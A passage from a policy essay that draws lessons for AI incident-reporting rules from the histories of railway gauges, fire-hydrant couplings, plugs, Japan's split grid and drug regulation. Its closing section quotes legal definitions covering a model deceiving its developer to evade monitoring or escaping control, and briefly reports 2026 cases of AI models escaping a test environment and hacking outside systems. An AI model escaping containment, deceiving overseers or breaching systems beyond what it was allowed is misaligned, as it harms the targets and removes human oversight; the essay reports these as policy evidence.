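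In 1945, the railway administrator Harold Clapp drew up a plan to convert much of the network to standard gauge, but the bill was hard to divide. The federal government offered to pay half, with the states sharing the rest in proportion to population, according to Sarlines Railway Books' *The Break of Gauge* (2026). New South Wales, the most populous state, would have paid the largest state share even though it had no track to convert. South Australia protested loudly, and the premier of Western Australia was also hostile. The formula charged states by population regardless of what they stood to gain, unlike the compensation in the two-regulator example.

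The engineering was also harder than in the American South, where workers moved one rail 3 inches inwards. Queensland would have had to widen its track by more than 14 inches. A single-gauge network now connects Australia's major cities, but other breaks of gauge remain. In *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* (2009), Puffert still counted them among the "expensive burdens on commerce".

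Converting to another gauge was easier for European countries that did it early. The Netherlands gave up its broad gauge in the 1850s, when Prussia wanted a connection to Amsterdam and Rotterdam. Spain had little rail traffic with the rest of Europe until its network was already large. By 2001, according to Puffert, it had not converted because of the estimated $5 billion cost. Instead, it had begun installing cross-ties that could take either gauge during routine maintenance, to make a later conversion cheaper. It also built its high-speed lines to the standard gauge, which created a new break of gauge inside the country.

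Whether a rail network is worth converting to another gauge depends on traffic as well as the network's size. The American South converted thousands of miles of track at once when its traffic with the North had grown enough to justify it. In Spain, the network grew before cross-border traffic did.

### The Baltimore fire and the coupling standard

Fire hoses had a similar problem, but cities had much less reason to fix it. Early manufacturers patented their own hydrant designs and used different connections, partly to keep out competitors. A city's hoses fitted its own hydrants, so on most days nobody noticed that they didn't fit other cities' hydrants.

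On 7 February 1904, fire broke out in Baltimore's business district. Fire engines from Washington arrived by train within a few hours, but their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. More engines came from as far away as New York, but only some could connect. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings across seventy city blocks (Seck and Evans, *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*, NIST, 2004). People commonly cite the mismatched couplings as one cause of the damage, though nobody knows how much of it firefighters could have prevented with matching ones.

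Insurers and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) had called for a national coupling standard before the fire, with little success. An employee of the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, found about 600 sizes and variations of coupling in use across the country. Late in 1904, a staff member trying to put out a small fire at the bureau discovered that the hoses from two of its buildings would not connect.

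An NFPA committee set the standard for two hydrant connections in 1905. The smaller one, for a hose, is 2½ inches across with 7½ screw threads to the inch. The larger one, which supplies a fire engine's pump, is 4½ inches across with 4 threads to the inch. Fire chiefs, insurers and waterworks engineers endorsed these sizes, which were still the standard in 2004.

Few cities replaced their hydrants after the standard was endorsed. By 1914, only 287 of about 8,000 American cities and towns had couplings and hydrants that met it. In 1917, 897 cities had agreed to adopt the standard, but only 390 were using it. The number reached 700 by 1924. Some cities switched only after a major fire of their own.

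Seck and Evans surveyed the 48 most populous American cities a century after the Baltimore fire. No central record of hydrant sizes existed, so they started from a manufacturer's files and asked each city's fire chief to check the details. Their city-by-city list gives these totals:

| Connections that met the national standard | Cities |
|---|---|
| Both hose and pumper | 18 |
| Hose only | 22 |
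| Pumper only | 3 |
| Neither | 5 |

The usual headline figure, that 18 of 48 cities fully complied, makes the standard look less successful than it was. Forty of the cities had the standard hose connection, and most of the remaining differences were in the larger pumper connection. The survey also leaves out smaller places, and Seck and Evans note that hydrants in districts around the big cities were generally standard. Still, while Baltimore's hydrants fully met the standard by then, Washington's did not, because their pumper connections were half an inch too narrow.

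Fire services handle mismatched couplings by carrying adapters. Crews in Maryland near the Washington border have them on their engines, and Seck and Evans write that engines commonly carry adapters for every area where they may have to work. Adapters cost far less than replacing a city's hydrants and, unlike the railroads' steam hoists, cost almost nothing to use. Once neighbouring crews have them, a city gains little in an ordinary year from changing its hydrants, so the old sizes can last as long as the hydrants do.

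Crews carry adapters for the places where they expect to go, so the engines that come from further away to fight a very large fire are the least likely to have the right one. In October 1991, a fire in the hills of Oakland, California, killed 25 people and destroyed almost 2,900 homes. Crews who came to help had standard 2½-inch couplings, while Oakland's hydrants took 3-inch ones. The mismatch was one of many problems that day, so it would be wrong to blame the losses on it. But although the standard was 86 years old by then, Oakland replaced all its hydrants only after the fire.

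### How far this applies to legal requirements

Breaks of gauge cost the railroads money every day, and the sums appeared in their annual reports, but odd-sized hydrants may cost a city nothing for decades, so the city always has something more urgent to spend money on. Incompatibilities could go unfixed for the same reason in any AI safety requirement whose results authorities need to share only in an emergency. Authorities could guard against this by exchanging a mock report every year, so that they discover a missing or outdated mapping between two forms in a drill. Hudson's company similarly found out on a quiet line how many miles a gang could convert before it tired.

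A reporting form is much cheaper to change than track or hydrants, so a late agreement on formats need not be nearly as expensive as a late agreement on gauges. An agency that designs its own form can revise it without altering 45,000 railway cars. But if a statute lists the contents of a report, the legislature has to amend it. Years of earlier reports will also stay in the old format, and developers may have built software around it. Still, these problems are small enough that authorities can try a format for a few years before they settle on it.

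Incompatible laws also cause a milder problem than incompatible track. A train cannot run on the wrong gauge, but a developer can usually send different reports to two authorities. The closest railway equivalent is mixed-gauge track, where a third rail lets trains of both gauges use the same route. Britain's Great Western Railway ran some of its main routes this way for years. Writing a second report is much less work than laying a third rail, so when only the paperwork differs, companies probably lose less than the railway comparison suggests.

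Test methods are more like railway track, because they get harder to replace the longer they are in use. A developer or authority that switches to a new safety test loses much of its ability to compare new models with past ones, and the longer it has used the old test, the more results this affects. But few safety tests are likely to last as long as a hose connection designed in 1905, which can still do its job today.

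## Mains plugs, voltages and grid frequencies

Differences in electrical standards can be fairly harmless or cause serious problems. Travellers can use foreign sockets with an adapter that costs a few euros. But Japan's eastern and western power grids run at different frequencies, and after the March 2011 earthquake the converters between them could carry only a small part of the power that Tokyo lacked.

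### Why plugs and voltages stayed different

When electricity first reached homes in the 1880s, people used it mainly for lighting. They often ran irons, fans and other appliances from light sockets, according to Wikipedia's *History of AC power plugs and sockets*. As wall sockets spread, many countries designed their own. WorldStandards, a reference site on plugs, lists at least 15 styles today. According to the site, these countries had some reason not to copy the American plug, which it describes as wobbly and unsafe.

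Voltages diverged too. Homes in Japan and much of the Americas run on roughly 100 to 127 volts, and homes in most other places on 220 to 240. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, so the wires can be thinner. But a country that switched to the higher voltage would have to replace or convert the low-voltage appliances in its homes. Plugs present the same difficulty on a larger scale. EVS's *safety of world plugs and sockets*, an article from Estonia's standards organisation, explains that changing them would have meant replacing billions of sockets and appliances.

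Governments could tolerate the differences because few people need one country's plugs to match another's. A washing machine usually stays in one country, and it works no better if households abroad have the same sockets. Manufacturers can fit different cords to otherwise similar machines. People carry phones and laptops across borders, but most of their chargers accept 100 to 240 volts and need only a plug adapter.

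Continental Europeans often don't need an adapter. The Europlug, a slim two-pin plug for small appliances, fits most sockets in the EU outside Ireland, Malta and Cyprus. Another common plug, for heavier appliances, fits both German and French sockets, as REFIT Platform's *Opinion on the submission by a citizen on Plugs and Sockets* (2017) describes. Designers made both plugs to fit existing wall sockets.

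A simple travel adapter changes the shape of the connection but not the voltage. A basic heater's power draw rises with the square of the voltage, so a 1,500-watt hairdryer made for 120 volts would draw about 5,500 watts at 230 volts, until it burned out or blew a fuse. Some sockets allow the same mistake without an adapter. *AC power plugs and sockets* describes a Thai socket that accepts American plugs although Thailand's supply is 230 volts. A crosswalk between two incident forms could similarly match their "severity" boxes even though the two authorities measure severity differently.

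### The attempt at a universal plug

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets international electrical standards, began work on a common household plug in the early 1930s. It published the result, IEC 60906-1, in 1986 (Museum of Plugs and Sockets, *IEC 60906-1*), by which time most countries had long since wired their homes.

Few countries have adopted it. South Africa uses the standard unchanged, while Brazil uses a modified version. The museum dates Brazil's adoption to 2002 and South Africa's to 2013, though WorldStandards puts Brazil's in 2007. EVS also lists Paraguay as an adopter. Both Brazil and South Africa still allow other plugs, so the universal plug has not replaced the older ones even there.

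The EU considered a common plug after an Italian who had moved to Britain wrote to ask for one. The request went to the REFIT Platform, a panel of stakeholders and national governments that advised the European Commission on simplifying EU law. The platform estimated that a change would cost society €100 billion, or about €200 for each person in the EU at the time, and create some 700,000 tons of electrical waste. The old and new systems would also have to coexist for more than 75 years. The platform did not show how it calculated these figures, so they are only a rough guide. But it also found all the existing systems safe, which left little to gain beyond convenience, and it recommended against the change.

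The governments that commented mostly agreed, but two of them disagreed about safety. One expected more deaths and electric shocks while electricians rewired homes. The other thought a common plug would eventually make people safer because they would use fewer adapters, which are meant only for temporary use. Both could be right, but the extra danger would come first and the benefit might take most of a century.

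Phone chargers were a better candidate for a common standard than mains plugs. The European Commission (2021) reported that consumers spent about €2.4 billion a year on separately sold chargers, and that unused and discarded chargers produced an estimated 11,000 tonnes of waste a year. Changing Europe's plugs would create as much waste as chargers do in more than 60 years at that rate. People also replace their phones every few years, so a new connector spreads quickly without any work on buildings. The EU now requires new phones to have a USB-C charging port.

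### Different shapes, similar tests

Countries have aligned plug safety tests much more closely than plug shapes. The IEC 60884 series of international standards sets safety and testing requirements without prescribing any type or size of plug. EVS notes that international standards also guide insulation requirements and testing protocols whatever the plug looks like.

The EU's Low Voltage Directive harmonises safety law for a wide range of electrical equipment, but it excludes ordinary household plugs and sockets. National rules still govern these products and how they are tested. Even where countries' tests are similar, they do little good if sellers ignore them. In the ten years before the REFIT Platform's opinion, EU countries issued 18,909 alerts about dangerous products, of which about 1,000 concerned plugs or adapters. The platform recommended spending more on finding such products.

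Safety tests for plugs were easier to align than plug shapes. An electric shock is as dangerous in Lisbon as in London, so countries have little reason to want different insulation. A country can also apply a new test to next year's plugs without replacing any sockets, whereas a new plug shape is useless until the sockets match. For AI requirements, nearly the reverse is true, because a form is easier to change than a test.

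### Japan's two grids

Household current alternates in direction, completing 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in eastern Japan, including Tokyo, and 60 in western Japan, including Osaka. The split goes back to the 19th century, when Tokyo's electricity companies bought their equipment mainly from Germany and companies in western Japan bought theirs from the United States (Haarscher, Bruner and colleagues, 2014, *The Japanese Electricity System 15 months After March 11th 2011*). Generators on one grid have to turn in step, so engineers cannot simply wire the two halves together.

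A frequency converter gets round this by turning one grid's alternating current into direct current, which flows only one way and so has no frequency. It then turns the direct current into alternating current at the other grid's frequency. The converter at Sakuma, in central Japan, can pass up to 300 megawatts, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's encyclopedia entry *周波数変換所* (2007).

Sakuma was due to open in November 1965. Until then, utilities moved capacity between the grids mainly by switching over power stations that could generate at either frequency, which took from a few minutes to a quarter of an hour. In *佐久間周波数変換所*, an engineer's description of the new converter, Kuwahara expected the eastern grid to have a capacity of about 11 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 1965. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Sakuma's 0.3 GW was equal to nearly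 3% of the eastern grid's capacity.

By March 2011, three converters could carry about 1 GW between them, just over 1% of the roughly 82 GW of capacity held by the utilities serving Tokyo and the north-east. Converter capacity had tripled since 1965, but the utilities' capacity had grown more than sevenfold, so the converters' share had fallen. In March 2009 the grid council ESCJ had proposed adding 0.3 GW of converters (*東京中部間連系設備の増強に係わる提言*, 2013), but even with that addition the share would have been smaller than in 1965.

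### The shortage of March 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March cut the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) supply from about 52 GW to 31 GW, about 10 GW short of the 41 GW peak demand it expected. These figures come from *「計画停電」の実施状況等について* (2011), a report by the economy ministry (METI) on the blackouts that followed. The 31 GW already included as much power as other regions could send over the existing links, according to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *今後の電力需給及び計画停電について* (2011), a notice issued two days after the earthquake.

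Western Japan could probably have supplied more power. Haarscher and colleagues quote an executive at Mitsubishi Electric Power Products who thought the western utilities could have covered TEPCO's peak demand if the links had been large enough. His company sells grid equipment, so he had an interest in saying so, but the capacity figures partly support him. In the 2010 fiscal year, the six utilities on the western grid had about 16 GW more capacity than their combined peak demand. They needed to hold some of that in reserve, and some plants would have been closed for maintenance, but 1 GW was still a small part of the surplus.

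TEPCO had to cut power to one group of districts after another, for up to three hours at a time. It did so on ten weekdays between 14 and 28 March, according to *電力需給対策について* (相田, 2012), a briefing by a regional official of the economy ministry. The plan spared most of central Tokyo. Elsewhere, TEPCO could at first cut power only in large blocks, so essential facilities lost it too.

Damaged and closed power stations caused most of the shortage, so larger converters would not have prevented it. Even 3 GW of converter capacity would have left TEPCO about 8 GW short of the forecast demand. But actual demand was much lower because people saved power and the blackouts held it down. On 17 March it reached 33 GW, and another 2 GW of supply would have been valuable because the margin was so thin that the economy minister appealed for further savings.

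The converters were most valuable in the first weeks. An adapter can only pass on what the other side has to spare, and by summer the west was running short too. Local governments had blocked nuclear reactors from restarting after maintenance, and the same regional briefing put the combined reserve margin of the six western utilities at zero. In the east, the government ordered large users to cut their peak consumption by 15%, and some steel companies complied partly by moving production to western Japan.

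### Expanding the converters

After the disaster, a government study group recommended raising the converters' capacity to 2.1 GW by about 2020 and then to 3 GW as soon as possible. Some of the increase came from the third converter, which had been running below its full rating in 2011. The rest came from a new 0.9 GW link between Hida and Shinano, which opened in 2021, according to Hitachi's *日立製周波数変換設備を用いた中部電力パワーグリッド飛騨変換所が完成* (2021).

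The larger link was soon needed. In March 2022, another earthquake closed power stations in the east, and a few days later cold, cloudy weather raised demand and cut solar output. Utilities prevented a blackout by using the full transfer capacity from central Japan to Tokyo, running thermal power stations harder and asking large customers to save power, according to the Cabinet Office's *3月22日 東京電力及び東北電力管内における需給ひっ迫について* (2022). The earthquake had also cut the capacity of the lines from the north-east to Tokyo from 5 GW to 2.5 GW. Both regions run at 50 hertz, so power can pass between them without conversion, but the shared standard could not make up for the lost line capacity.

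Link capacity can't be added once an emergency has begun, and the expansion to 3 GW is late. OCCTO, the national body that coordinates Japan's grids, originally planned to finish it by March 2028 at a construction cost of about ¥184 billion. Difficult negotiations over land have delayed it until November 2031, according to OCCTO's *広域系統整備計画の進捗状況について* (2026). The work also requires some existing converters to shut down for long periods, which will temporarily reduce the link's capacity.

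Planners considered 2.1 GW too little because it would be enough only if the public put up with power saving and rolling blackouts for about a month after a disaster. They also compared new converters with building 0.9 GW of gas turbines on each side. In OCCTO's *東京中部間連系設備に係る広域系統整備計画の変更について* (2021), the converters cost ¥13 to ¥14 billion a year and the turbines ¥21 billion, not counting fuel. Converters can also change the flow of power instantly, whereas an idle turbine takes time to start.

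Changing the whole country to 60 hertz would cost far more. Japan's energy agency estimated about ¥10 trillion for the power companies' equipment alone, according to Kyodo News' *Unifying Japan's power frequencies would cost 10 trillion yen* (2012). That is more than 50 times the cost of the current expansion, and factories would also have to replace motors and generators. Keeping both frequencies is reasonable at these prices, as long as Japan pays for enough converters.

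The two frequencies coexisted for more than a century because, on most days, each half of the country could generate its own power. Even in ordinary trading, the limited link between the halves regularly splits Japan's wholesale electricity market into eastern and western areas with different prices, according to OCCTO. That was tolerable, but the link's limited capacity became a serious constraint when Tokyo lost 40% of its supply.

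Authorities that rely on adapters between their AI rules could make the same mistake. Suppose an agency has two officials who convert foreign incident reports into its own format, and each can convert five a day. That is enough if ten reports arrive in a month. But if a fault in a widely used model produces 400 reports in a week, the officials will need eight working weeks to convert them. An annual drill with one mock report, like the one the fire-hose case suggests, would show that the conversion works but not reveal the backlog. The agency would have to practise with as many reports as it might receive in a very bad week.

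## Drug approval: a common file and separate decisions

Drug regulators deliberately chose which of their rules to unify. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the EU, Japan and the United States sends all three authorities much the same file, and each authority makes its own decision. After approval, the authorities receive reports of side effects in a common electronic format and medical vocabulary, but each decides for itself whether to add a warning or take the drug off the market.

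### The International Council for Harmonisation

The US National Academies point out that if two authorities require different data on a medicine, a company may have to repeat clinical trials and animal studies, which raises costs and delays treatment.

In April 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States met in Brussels to plan a conference on the problem. The European industry association hosted the meeting, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. It led to the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which had six founding parties: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Commission, Japan's health ministry and each region's association of drug companies. ICH aims to eliminate differences in the technical requirements for developing drugs, according to BfArM's *ICH*, a page by a German drug regulator. In October 2015, ICH became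 a non-profit organisation under Swiss law, according to its anniversary publication (ICH, 2021), and "Conference" in its name became "Council".

ICH writes guidelines, which take effect in a country only when its regulator adopts them. Many of them cover methods, such as how to run a clinical trial or test how long a drug keeps. By 2000, the three regions had agreed on many of these methods, but a company still had to arrange the results differently for each regulator.

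### The Common Technical Document

Before the Common Technical Document (CTD), Japan required the Gaiyo, which organised and summarised the technical information. Europe asked for expert reports and tables, and the FDA had its own guidance on the format of an application. The CTD replaced these with one structure of five modules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the EU, sets out this structure in *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021).

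| Module | Contents | Common to all regions? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, proposed label and other regional documents | No |
| 2 | Overviews and summaries of the evidence | Yes |
| 3 | Quality: what the drug contains and how the company makes and checks it | Yes, with a section for regional information |
| 4 | Reports of laboratory and animal studies | Yes |
| 5 | Reports of studies in people | Yes |

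Only modules 2 to 5 are strictly part of the CTD. Each authority decides what goes into module 1, so none had to give up forms that its own laws prescribe. In the example of two regulators choosing a format, each lost 3 by giving up its own. A regional module like module 1 lets each avoid part of that loss and still gain from sharing the other modules.

The guideline also avoids some disputes by accommodating both sides. For example, it specifies margins that suit both the A4 paper used in Europe and Japan and the shorter, wider sheet used in the United States. But it is "not intended to indicate what studies are required", so two authorities can accept the same file and still disagree about whether it contains enough evidence.

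In July 2003, the CTD became mandatory for new medicines in the EU and Japan, while the FDA "strongly recommended" it, according to EUPATI's patient course *Format of the Submission*. Its electronic version has since spread well beyond the founders. RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a professional society's textbook, lists the EU and ten countries, including China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Jordan, as accepting or requiring it in early 2025.

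### One side-effect report, two regulators

Clinical trials often involve too few people to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. An individual case safety report describes what happened to one patient, according to FDA's copy of the ICH guide (FDA, 2022). ICH's E2B standard sets the electronic format for these reports.

Suppose a doctor in Lyon treats a woman whose liver suddenly failed three weeks after she started a new drug. The doctor tells the manufacturer, which sells the drug in both the EU and the United States. To make a valid report, the company needs only a patient, at least one person reporting the facts, at least one reaction and at least one suspect drug. It can add test results and other details later.

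Next, someone at the company codes the reaction using MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, by finding the entry closest to the doctor's words. That entry belongs to a "preferred term", in this case acute hepatic failure, which belongs to three successively broader groups. The first covers liver failure in general, and the last covers all disorders of the liver and bile ducts. Each term has the same numerical code in every language, so the coder can choose a French term and an analyst in Maryland will see the English one. MedDRA now exists in 27 languages, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*.

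The company's software then puts the codes into an E2B message, along with the patient's details, the drugs she took and a written account of the case. It sends the message to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of side effects, and to the FDA. Each authority's system returns an acknowledgement that either confirms it could read the report or lists the problems. Both copies carry the same worldwide case number, so an analyst who sees both can tell that they describe the same woman.

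The two authorities can require somewhat different information. E2B lets regions add their own fields and terms, as ECA Academy's *FDA´s Implementation Guide for ICH E2B (R3)* notes, so it works as a common core. ICH (2025) explains in a training module that the code lists are separate from the main guide, so ICH can update a list without changing the message format. ICH also supplies a tool that converts reports between the current version of E2B, published in 2013, and the previous one, so authorities and companies don't all have to switch on the same day.

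The shared format works even though the rules on when to report also differ. The EU requires companies to report every serious case within 15 days. The FDA applies its 15-day limit only to serious cases that are also unexpected, meaning the drug's American label does not already mention the reaction. If that label warns of acute liver failure, the company must send the Lyon report to the EU within 15 days but does not have to meet that deadline for the FDA.

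The vocabulary is most useful when analysts count reports. Suppose the FDA has 500 reports about the drug, and ten of them, or 2%, mention acute liver failure. If only 0.2% of reports about other drugs mention it, the reaction is ten times as common among this drug's reports, and analysts say the proportional reporting ratio is ten. That gives the FDA a good reason to investigate, and to ask EMA how many cases it has under the same term. It does not prove that the drug damages the liver, because doctors may report more cases after reading about one in the news.

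If companies had described those ten cases in ten different ways, a computer might have counted ten different reactions with one case each. Standard fields would not have solved this, because companies could have entered different terms in the same box. Even with MedDRA, two coders may choose different terms for the same illness, such as "hepatic failure" and "acute hepatic failure", but an analyst can find both by searching the broader group. For AI incident reports, authorities would likewise need common categories as well as a common form.

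### What each authority decides for itself

Each authority decides whether to approve a drug and what its label should say, including who should take it and what warnings doctors need. Both decisions depend on how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. A small chance of liver failure may be acceptable in a drug for an otherwise untreatable cancer but not in one for hay fever. When the balance is less clear, two competent authorities can read the same trial and reach different conclusions.

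Kashoki and colleagues, officials of EMA and the FDA, compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new medicines between 2014 and 2016. The initial decisions agreed in 91% of cases, according to a summary by the lawyer Grégoire Paquet. Agreement rose to 98% once the agencies had considered resubmitted applications and requests for re-examination.

*EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that only two disagreements remained. The EU approved corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, but the United States approved neither. Ataluren's European approval was conditional on further evidence, and in March 2025 the European Commission declined to renew it because later studies had not confirmed the benefit.

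The agencies' decisions differed most often because they reached different conclusions about whether a drug worked. The second most common reason was that they had seen different clinical data. Companies usually applied to the FDA first, so EMA often received data from extra trials or longer follow-up of the same patients, as EMA explains in its account of the study. In those cases, EMA was more likely to grant standard approval or allow a broader use. Some other disagreements were about data reliability or manufacturing quality.

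The agencies also differed in how often they approved drugs early, on less complete evidence. Among 25 cancer applications, the FDA gave accelerated approval to 12, while EMA used its comparable routes for seven. But EMA approved more applications in the first round of review. Its procedure lets it pause the review deadline while a company sends more data. When the FDA approved a drug in the second round, it mostly relied on data that EMA had already received in the first.

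The 91% agreement rate is only weak evidence of common standards, because companies seldom submit drugs they expect regulators to reject, so most applications succeed. If two agencies each approved 95% of applications at random, they would still agree on about 90% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). Better evidence is that reviewers at the two agencies raised very similar scientific questions about the same applications. EMA credits closer cooperation since 2003 for the agreement, but the study did not include earlier decisions, so it cannot show whether agreement increased. The study also covered a short period and left out some important types of biological medicine.

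Labels differ more often than approvals. *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications granted* found that over three years EMA and the FDA frequently approved new cancer drugs for different uses. Neither the maturity of the data nor the design of the main trials explained the differences, and the paper suggests that the agencies' policies may be the cause. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Study*, reports on a comparison of 263 drugs that the FDA, EMA and the Swiss regulator had all approved. The FDA was the most likely of the three to approve a drug for a broader group of patients than the trials had covered.

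*FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined cancer drugs that the FDA approved through its faster procedures between 2019 and 2023. The EMA later approved 28 of the uses examined. In 19 of those cases, it relied on the same main trial as the FDA but differed on the measure of success, the group of patients or the data cutoff date. According to RAPS's *Study*, Kim and colleagues argue that such differences give patients unequal access to treatment. This disadvantages patients in slower or stricter countries, but a narrower label can also protect patients for whom nobody has tested the drug.

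Separate reviews need not delay most drugs by much. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, which covers 2013 to 2023, found that EMA approved drugs about a month later than the FDA on average, among drugs that both agencies approved. The gap was much larger for some drugs, including one that EMA approved nine years later and another that it approved 11 years earlier.

### Thalidomide

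The best-known argument for keeping decisions separate comes from the thalidomide case, which predates ICH. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957. It eventually went on sale in more than 40 countries, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, including missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 children.

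The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide. Under the law at the time, it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and asked for more several times, restarting the 60 days each time. In early 1961, she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time, and she began to ask whether the drug could also harm a fetus. The company had no good evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

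Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in West Germany in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to birth defects. Richardson-Merrell gave up its application to sell the drug in the United States the following March. If the United States had automatically recognised West Germany's approval, American pharmacies could have sold thalidomide for about a year before Grünenthal withdrew it. Some Americans took it anyway, because Richardson-Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors in what it described as trials. The FDA later identified 17 affected children in the United States.

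When regulators decide independently, it is less likely that every country approves a dangerous drug but more likely that at least one does. Suppose three regulators each have a 10% chance of approving such a drug. If one of them decides for all three countries, there is a 10% chance that the drug goes on sale in all of them. If they decide independently, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one country approves the drug rises to about 27%. The average number of countries that approve it is the same under both arrangements. With separate decisions, however, a country that refuses the drug gives the others a reason to look again.

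Regulators are not fully independent of one another, especially if they read the same file. If a company leaves an unfavourable study out of the CTD, every authority that receives the file may be misled. Separate decisions help most when reviewers also check the evidence in different ways. The FDA, for example, routinely asks for data on individual patients and repeats companies' analyses, which the EMA has traditionally done much less.

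Caution can also delay access to useful drugs. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that several had reached American patients years after British ones. The thalidomide case also supports sharing information between countries. Canada left the drug on sale until March 1962, and the Japanese manufacturer did not recall it until September, ten months after the West German withdrawal. Countries that had made the wrong decision needed to learn quickly what doctors elsewhere were seeing. In 1968, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme to pool countries' side-effect reports.

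### Objections to ICH

Drug companies had an unusually large role in writing their own rules. According to ECA Academy's *India blocks further Expansion of the ICH Harmonisation*, industry associations made up half of ICH's founding parties, while the WHO, Health Canada and the European Free Trade Association were only observers. In a 2002 article in Social Studies of Science, the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued that ICH had loosened safety testing and used the promise of innovation to justify it.

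One disputed standard was the length of toxicity studies in animals such as dogs. The FDA had generally wanted 12 months and the EU had accepted six. In 1998, ICH settled on nine, although the EU could still accept six. Supporters of shorter studies argued that the last few months rarely revealed anything important and that repeating studies wasted animals. The two sides disagreed about how much safety would be lost with shorter studies, and companies had an interest in the answer.

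Industry influence is less worrying when it affects the format of an application rather than the tests required. A company saves money on a shorter animal study even if the study misses something, but putting the summaries before the full reports doesn't make patients less safe. Companies also know better than anyone how much work it takes to prepare three versions of a file. Separate decisions also offer some protection, since a regulator that finds the evidence too thin can refuse the drug or ask for more.

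Poorer countries had good reason to complain about their exclusion. In 2003, ICH issued a guideline for testing whether medicines would keep in hot climates, although the countries concerned had no vote. ICH had chosen a humidity of 65% for some of the tests, but Southeast Asian regulators decided on 75%. ICH withdrew the guideline in 2006 and left the matter to the regions and the WHO.

Exclusion from ICH also affected a regulator's reputation. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that the WHO linked its definition of a "stringent" regulatory authority to ICH membership until ICH's growth led the WHO to propose a change. Before the 2015 reform, India and some patient groups wanted the WHO to stop taking part in ICH.

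The reform opened membership to more countries. ICH had 16 members and 28 observers in November 2018 (Pink Sheet, *ICH Wraps Up Organizational Changes To Deliver On Global Initiative Promise*, 2018), and 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, 2026). Egypt became the first African member when ICH had 21 members (Citeline, *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP*). Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025.

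New members still have to accept rules that others wrote. To join, a national regulator must already have implemented at least three ICH guidelines, which cover stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials (SBE News, 2025). But members can help revise the guidelines. ICH published a new version of the stability guideline on 26 November 2026, 19 months after the draft, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*. Regulators can now start implementing it.

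The CTD became mandatory in the EU and Japan 13 years after the Brussels meeting, and E2B's current version appeared a decade later. The last stage of the CTD negotiations took only about four months, from ICH's publication of a draft for comment in July 2000 to its approval of the final text that November. Authorities then needed almost three years to put the CTD into use, partly because they and the companies had to replace established ways of preparing and reviewing files. Most AI authorities have few established practices to replace yet.

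## AI incident reports

AI incident reports, like reports of drug side effects, help authorities notice when events in different places have a common cause. But AI authorities do not yet share a form, a vocabulary or case numbers.

### Definitions, deadlines and recipients

The three states' shared definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event, listed in the official text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025):

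- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

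A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed.

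The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a reporting deadline for each type of event.

| Jurisdiction | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
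| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
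| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

The EU allows more time to report a death than a security breach. This may be because a breach can spread while the company investigates, whereas it may take a week or more to find out whether a model contributed to a death.

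### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested these definitions. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two other incidents. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company waited a month before emailing a general government inbox about it. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later.

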